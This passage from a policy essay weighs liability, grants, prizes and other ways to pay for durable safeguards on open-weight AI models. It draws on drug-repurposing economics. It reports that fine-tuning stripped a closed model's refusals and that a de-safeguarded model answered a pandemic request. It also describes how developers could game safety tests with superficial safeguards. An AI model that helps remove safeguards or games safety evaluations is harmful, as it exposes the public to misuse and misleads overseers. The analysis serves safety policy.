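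In this example, no level of liability would lead the developer to publish the model with its safeguard. The developer would have to pay for at least 14% of the harm before the safeguard was worth its cost, but above 13% it would rather not publish. A developer that earned $12 million from the release would publish with the safeguard if it had to pay for between 14% and 29% of the harm. Liability therefore works best on developers that capture a good share of their model's value, which many open-weight developers do not.

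A direct duty does better here only because the safeguard lasts. At 10% durability, which is closer to what refusal training achieves against a determined attacker, the duty would prevent $6 million of harm at a cost of $5 million. If even a fifth of the people the safeguard stopped then switched to another model, the duty would cost more than it saved. Regulators therefore have good reason to require tests and data filtering before they require any particular form of refusal training.

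Drug makers have stopped selling useful products because of lawsuits. Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin, a treatment for morning sickness, in 1983 after parents sued over birth defects, although studies did not show that the drug caused them. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again thirty years later. In AI, Meta's terms for Llama 4 bar companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision. That dispute was largely about personal data, so it is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to liability for misuse.

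If a model's harm exceeds its benefits and no safeguard lasts, a rule that keeps its weights private has worked. Whether a model is released therefore doesn't by itself show whether the law has succeeded.

### What open release is worth

Open models let businesses adapt AI to their own needs and keep their data on their own computers. They also give researchers access that a hosted service may not allow. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models are scarce. They propose deciding how open each model should be case by case, with wider access if its developer can show that the risks are under control.

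*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum essay, compares the harms and benefits of releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the harm comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, which is more than the essay's estimate of the ordinary economic benefits.

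The essay nevertheless concludes that publication would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep control of much more powerful AI. It does not campaign for release, however, and argues that openness would become harmful at higher levels of capability. The estimate of deaths is very uncertain. The essay puts the added chance of a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At 30 million deaths per pandemic, a 0.1% chance would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the higher figure requires either a chance of about 0.3% or deadlier pandemics.

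The benefit is even harder to estimate. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones closed would preserve much of the research benefit with less risk. The essay also accepts that the case for openness would weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models.

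The essay suggests a fifth option, which is to place a duty on companies that make DNA to order. It argues that stricter checks on customers and their orders could remove most of the risk from amateurs at this level of capability. The EU already requires sellers of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives to check that buyers have a legitimate reason for wanting them. Such rules work whichever model a criminal uses, and whether or not its safeguards are intact. They don't help against fraud or hacking, which need no special materials.

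### Whether restricting weights misses the target

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting the release of weights does not stop people from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, because customers can also fine-tune hosted models. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on only ten examples for less than $0.20. The paper also argues that restrictions would push people towards foreign providers and local models, where nobody can monitor what they do.

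The first point is a good reason to regulate hosted fine-tuning as well, but a poor reason to leave open weights alone, because a host keeps powers that the publisher of a model's weights gives up. The evidence for the second point is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted AI chips in about seven months, and 69% of organisations in a 2025 survey knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. These figures show that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased harm overall. For that to be true, the people who evaded them would have to do more damage than everyone would have done without them.

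The paper instead proposes putting controls into the chips that run AI. New chips would keep a tamper-resistant record of any training run above a set size, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to report regularly. This could help regulators see who is training very large models. But removing a model's refusals takes too little computing to be recorded, and someone could do it on an older chip without the controls. The proposal therefore has the same gap as the computing thresholds that the paper criticises in European law.

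## Designing payment for safety work that cannot be sold

Regulation and liability make someone in the industry pay for safety work, and a developer that earns little from an open model may decide not to release it. A government or charity can avoid this by paying for the work. It can pay the costs in advance (push funding) or pay only for a specified result (pull funding). Economists have worked out both options in detail for off-patent drugs, where the result is easy to specify because the FDA either approves a new use or doesn't.

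### What the drug proposals would pay

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Generic Drug Repurposing for Common Diseases* (2024) proposes a cash prize for any organisation that runs the trials and wins FDA approval for a new use of a generic drug. The funder would pay in yearly instalments, based on how many prescriptions doctors wrote for the new use and how much it improved patients' health. It would measure health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Each DALY averted would earn $3,770, a quarter of the $15,080 that a full-time worker on the American minimum wage makes in a year. Other firms could keep selling the drug, so it would stay cheap.

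The prize also has to be large enough to attract firms. The proposal estimates the necessary amount at $368 million when a drug can go straight into mid-stage trials, and nearly $3 billion when researchers must first find a candidate. Both sums are meant to give a 66% chance of at least one approval. To limit overpayment, the funder would pay no more than 1.5 times these amounts.

The cap on total payment affects a firm's earnings more than the price per DALY does. In the proposal's examples of the simpler route, the funder pays about $550 million each for a stroke drug and a Long Covid drug, although the stroke drug averts seven times as many DALYs. A firm would reach the cap sooner with the stroke drug but would earn no more overall. By the proposal's estimates, the public would still gain $38 worth of health per dollar spent on the stroke drug and $5.50 per dollar spent on the Long Covid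 drug.

Market Shaping Accelerator's *Incentivizing Generic Drug Repurposing in the United States*, a University of Chicago brief updated in April 2025, suggests several federal agencies that could pay. Medicare and Medicaid could share what they save with the organisation that sponsored the research, but they have no established way to pay drug developers directly. The Department of Veterans Affairs can negotiate with developers, and ARPA-H, a health research agency, could run a pilot. Private insurers would benefit too, but each would prefer that the others paid.

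### How large a prize should be

Budish and colleagues give two rules for setting a prize. One is for a funder that knows the cost of the research, c, and its probability of success, p. The smallest prize that works is then c ÷ p, so a $300 million trial with an even chance of success needs a prize of $600 million.

Usually the firm knows p better than the funder does. A funder that knows only the cost and the social value of success, V, can choose the prize Π that keeps its worst possible mistake small. If the prize is slightly too low and the firm declines, society loses up to c(V ÷ Π − 1). If the firm was certain to succeed, the funder overpays by Π − c. Raising the prize reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

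Π = √(cV)

If success is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, the prize should be ten times that cost. Firms with less than a 10% chance of success will then stay away, even though society would want some of them to try. A large prize can also start a wasteful race between firms doing the same research. Budish and colleagues suggest that an auction might help, because firms would compete by offering to accept a smaller prize instead of by racing to finish first.

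### What grants can buy

With push funding, the funder does not have to estimate how large a reward will attract a firm, but it does have to choose the right project and check that the recipient does the work. Budish and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Michael Kremer and others that push funding works best when the result is close enough for the funder to specify exactly what it wants, such as a trial of metformin in breast cancer.

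A grant could pay once for a good training-data filter that every developer then uses. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data cheaply, but extending their method will cost more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that internet text comes in many languages, and that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. The funder would also have to be careful about who receives the filter, because someone could run it over the public web to collect the documents it was meant to remove.

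Shared tests of safeguards are another good use of grants. Attackers can weaken a safeguard by fine-tuning a model, merging it with another, deleting some of its weights or compressing it, and no existing set of tests covers all of these methods. No developer can expect to earn much from building such a set, and a developer that built one anyway might choose tests its own model passes.

The people who build a safeguard may not be able to put it into use. *Pathways for non-manufacturers to drive generic drug repurposing for cancer* (Crittenden, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem among drug charities, which study new uses for generic drugs but find it hard to win FDA approval because they don't make the drugs. The paper proposes a "labeling-only" application, which would let them add a use to the label without supplying manufacturing data. In England, the National Health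 Service commissions generic makers to file the paperwork, and one of them won approval in 2023 for anastrozole to prevent breast cancer.

A university that designs a data filter is in a similar position, because only the upstream developer can apply the filter before training. The funder may therefore need a second contract that pays a developer to use it. Subsidies to upstream developers can also partly replace work that downstream firms would have done anyway, as in Tsoy's model. This is less of a worry for misuse safeguards.

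### Paying according to use

The Duke proposal relies on insurance claims to count the patients who receive the drug for its new use. It estimates that tracking these claims would cost $124,000 to set up and $130,000 a year to run, which is trivial compared with the prize. Nobody keeps comparable records of what people do with a downloaded model.

A rough substitute might be possible for hosted copies. Researchers have methods for inferring from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. A funder could use these methods to find which hosts run a version with a particular improvement, and pay the improvement's developer according to the traffic those hosts report.

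A payment that grows with use would suit reliability work, because more use by ordinary customers means more benefit. It would suit misuse safeguards badly, because it would grow with the number of customers who never intended any harm and would not fall when a fraudster removed the safeguard from a private copy.

### A prize for a durable safeguard

For misuse safeguards, a funder could pay for durability directly, since testers can measure it. The terms would have to be almost as definite as an FDA approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder sets these:

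- The developer publishes the weights of a model with at least 30 billion parameters that is about as capable as the best open models of its size.
- Five independent teams try to undo the safeguard. Each has three months, $50,000 of computing and the same collection of expert documents.
- The safeguard passes if it keeps at least 60% of its effect against every team, compared with a version of the model trained without it. An attack doesn't count if it lowers the model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth.
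- The safeguard has to keep passing for two years after release.

Suppose also that the safeguard costs $4 million to build and would prevent $30 million of harm a year if nobody removed it. At 60% durability it prevents $18 million a year, or $36 million over two years. The square-root rule gives a prize of √(4 × 36), or $12 million, which the funder could pay in four parts.

| Time | Condition | Payment ($ million) | Total so far ($ million) |
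|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Passes the first round of tests | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | Passes again, including against newly published attacks | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | Same | 3 | 9 |
| 24 months | Same | 3 | 12 |

A developer with a 50% chance of passing the first round and an 80% chance of passing each later one would expect to receive about $4.4 million, slightly more than the work costs. If new attacks appeared a little faster and lowered its chance in each later round to 70%, it would expect $3.8 million, less than the work costs, and would not try. Paying the full $12 million at release would raise the expected payment to $6 million, but the funder could then pay in full for a safeguard that somebody breaks a week later.

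The instalments therefore protect the funder but discourage developers, so a funder that insists on them should probably offer more than $12 million. The funder also has to pay the testers. Five teams working through four rounds would use up to $1 million of computing, and their salaries could easily exceed that.

### How a developer could win without making anyone safer

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that the lack of common tests for tampering may already encourage developers to rely on superficial safeguards. A prize would strengthen that temptation. A developer that knew which attacks to expect could train its model to resist only those, so the teams should choose their own attacks and keep them private until each round ends.

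A developer could also inflate the result by teaching the comparison version extra dangerous material, which would make the published model seem to have lost more dangerous knowledge than it did. To catch this, auditors would need to see the training records of both versions. Testers also tend to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so a developer might remove the stand-ins thoroughly but the dangerous knowledge itself carelessly.

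A developer could also collect the prize for one model and publish an equally capable one without the safeguard a month later. The contract can prevent this by ending the payments if the developer does so. It should also end them if anyone outside the five teams demonstrates an attack within the budget. A bounty for reporting such attacks would help, because people who find one might otherwise upload the altered model.

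No contract can stop other companies from publishing models. Suppose that six months after release, a rival publishes an equally capable model with no safeguard, and 80% of the people whom the safeguard was stopping switch to the rival's model. The safeguard then prevents $14.4 million of harm over the two years instead of $36 million. If the funder had foreseen this, the square-root rule would have given a prize of about $7.6 million. The funder could reserve the right to stop paying when a rival catches up, but developers can't control whether that happens and would want larger early payments to compensate for the risk.

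### Buying whole models in advance

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or subsidize its purchase, if someone develops it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes one for American open-weight models. The federal government would set performance and safety criteria and pay developers that meet them, without taking equity. Hedlin thinks this would require tens of billions of dollars. He also notes that some open-weight developers report trouble raising capital because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free.

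Most of the money would pay for capability, and how much safety it bought would depend on the test. A model could pass a weak test by refusing harmful requests on the day of delivery, then lose those refusals soon afterwards. If the test measured how well safeguards held up under attack, a developer that neglected them would risk losing payment for the entire model, which is a much stronger incentive than a $12 million prize.

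The commitment would also put more capable models into circulation, which is a drawback if their safeguards fail. Hedlin replies that Chinese models will spread regardless, and that the United States is better placed to develop safeguards that others can adopt. This argument is stronger for models that only match what people can already download than for an American model that is well ahead of those.

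### Making rights easier to enforce

Budish and colleagues also discuss ways to restore a firm's lost exclusivity. Electronic health records could show what each prescription is for, and Italy has tried setting the price of some cancer drugs according to the disease they treat. They caution that this requires extensive monitoring of patients and also rewards research that firms would have done anyway.

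Methods for tracing which model another was built from could help developers of open models find hosts that owe them licence fees. Higher fees would support reliability work but do little for misuse safeguards.

The other route is to keep the safety method secret. Budish and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that you know something without revealing it. In principle, a developer might use one to convince customers that it had filtered its training data without disclosing the filter. It is uncertain whether this is practical for a large training run, and secrecy would prevent other developers from learning how to build the same filter.

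### Delaying the weights

A developer can create its own period of exclusivity by selling hosted access first and publishing the weights later. Suppose hosted access brings in $3 million a month while the developer is the only seller and $1 million a month once others host the model. A six-month delay would then bring in an extra $12 million. The developer can also watch for misuse during that time.

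A six-month delay in releasing the weights makes the model less open, because businesses and researchers who need to run it themselves have to wait. The best open model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so many users would have moved to something newer by the time the weights came out.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes rewarding delayed releases with an exemption from antitrust law instead of money. The leading American developers want this exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. Those that use it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would cost the government little directly, but it would relax the rules that stop large competitors from colluding. It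 also addresses a different problem, which is that these companies currently publish few model weights.

Some proposals would never open the weights to everyone. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that in future only verified users might have access to certain models. This would exclude hobbyists and little-known researchers, and a single leak could undo the restriction. A developer could instead release part of a model and run the rest on its own servers. It could then charge for every use, but the model would not really be open-weight. Users could not work offline, responses would be slower, and attackers have been able to reconstruct the hidden part when it is small.

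### Selling certification and hosting

A developer could also publish the weights for free and sell a certified version. The buyer would get the same model with a record of independent tests, a check after each round of fine-tuning and perhaps a promise of compensation for errors. Another company could copy the weights but could not make that promise on the developer's behalf. This arrangement would reduce openness only slightly at first because the free version would remain available, though the developer would have some reason to make it less reliable than the paid one.

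An independent laboratory could certify a model that someone else developed, much as Crittenden and colleagues want charities to be able to add a use to a drug they don't make. Customers would benefit from the competition, but the model's developer would receive less of the income meant to pay for its safety work.

Selling safety together with hosting is the nearest equivalent to the fixed-dose combinations that drug companies turned to after losing exclusivity, which appeal because they are convenient. Before a complete HIV treatment was available in one tablet, some patients took up to 36 pills a day. A hosted model with filters is similarly convenient because the customer doesn't have to install or maintain the filters.

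Neither kind of bundle improves the original product. Doctors don't learn from a new combination tablet whether metformin prevents cancer, and a filter on Moonshot's servers doesn't protect anyone from a downloaded copy of Kimi. A developer that earns its money from hosting also has a reason to discourage people from running the model themselves, for example by publishing poor instructions or tightening the licence.

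### Who pays now

Most current funding is in grants, and little of it is specifically for safeguards on open-weight models. The closest match is *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) from Thinking Machines, an American company that recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The program offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, which pay for experiments but not salaries. Suggested topics include filters for hazardous data, tamper-resistant training, and how quickly a safeguard degrades as an attacker puts in more effort.

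Shared tools have attracted more money, although those described here are filters rather than lasting safeguards. ROOST, a non-profit that develops free online safety tools, started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes its work with ROOST on an open-weight model for classifying content. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) announces a partnership with the Canadian research institute Mila on tools to protect young people who use chatbots.

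The British government is the most active government in funding this work. The UK AI Security Institute set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, which covers misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the institute's Alignment Project has awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also supported the project. But it covers alignment research in general, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

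In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have planned one-year university grants of roughly $750,000 to $3 million under the AI Forge programme. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, reports that recipients would have to share their results as open source. Budish and colleagues attach a similar condition to push funding for drugs, where the public pays for research that anyone can use.

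Companies and foundations also pool money. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable donors among the fund's backers. The fund has more than $10 million, according to Granted AI, and has made two rounds of grants since 2023. The research non-profit FAR.AI distributes a $12 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to researchers nominated by experts, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Neither source of funding is specific to open models.

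ROOST, the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and FAR.AI's programme together total about $85 million over several years. That is less than a third of the estimated cost of developing one new use for an old drug. None of them offers a prize for a safeguard that lasts.

### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

It may be impossible to build a safeguard worth paying for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who used a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed. When he told the model he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, it answered. The article still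 rejects the common view that safety controls on open models are pointless.

A prize deals with this objection fairly well. If every safeguard fails the first round, the funder in the invented example has spent up to $250,000 on computing per entry, plus the testers' pay, and owes the developers nothing. A grant programme would have spent its whole budget. Displacement is a bigger problem for a prize, because the funder could pay $12 million for a safeguard that works perfectly but prevents very little harm.

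Defences outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders and quick repairs to software flaws, avoid both problems. Suppose that spending $12 million on repairs would prevent $20 million of harm. The durable safeguard is a better purchase than the repairs when it prevents $36 million of harm, but a worse one once a rival model has reduced the harm it prevents to $14.4 million. So before offering a prize, a funder should find out which other models an attacker could use.

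Some companies are already organising around defences outside the model. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that NVIDIA launched the alliance in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM and Dell, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends on the whole system around a model, including what the model has permission to do and how operators can stop it and recover. The alliance shares free defensive tools and has proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents, but it has not said how much its members will spend. Several members sell the hardware and software that such systems need, which gives them a commercial reason to take part but also to favour this kind of defence.

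Defences outside the model don't cover every harm. Someone making abusive images at home doesn't need to order materials or break into a network, so keeping the ability out of the model may be one of the few ways to intervene before the harm occurs. For hacking, Thinking Machines suggests research on training that improves defensive skills, such as finding and repairing flaws, more than offensive ones. Such a model could help defenders even after someone removes its refusals. But researchers would have to check that the model really lacked the offensive skills it seemed to lack, and that a little fine-tuning would not restore them.
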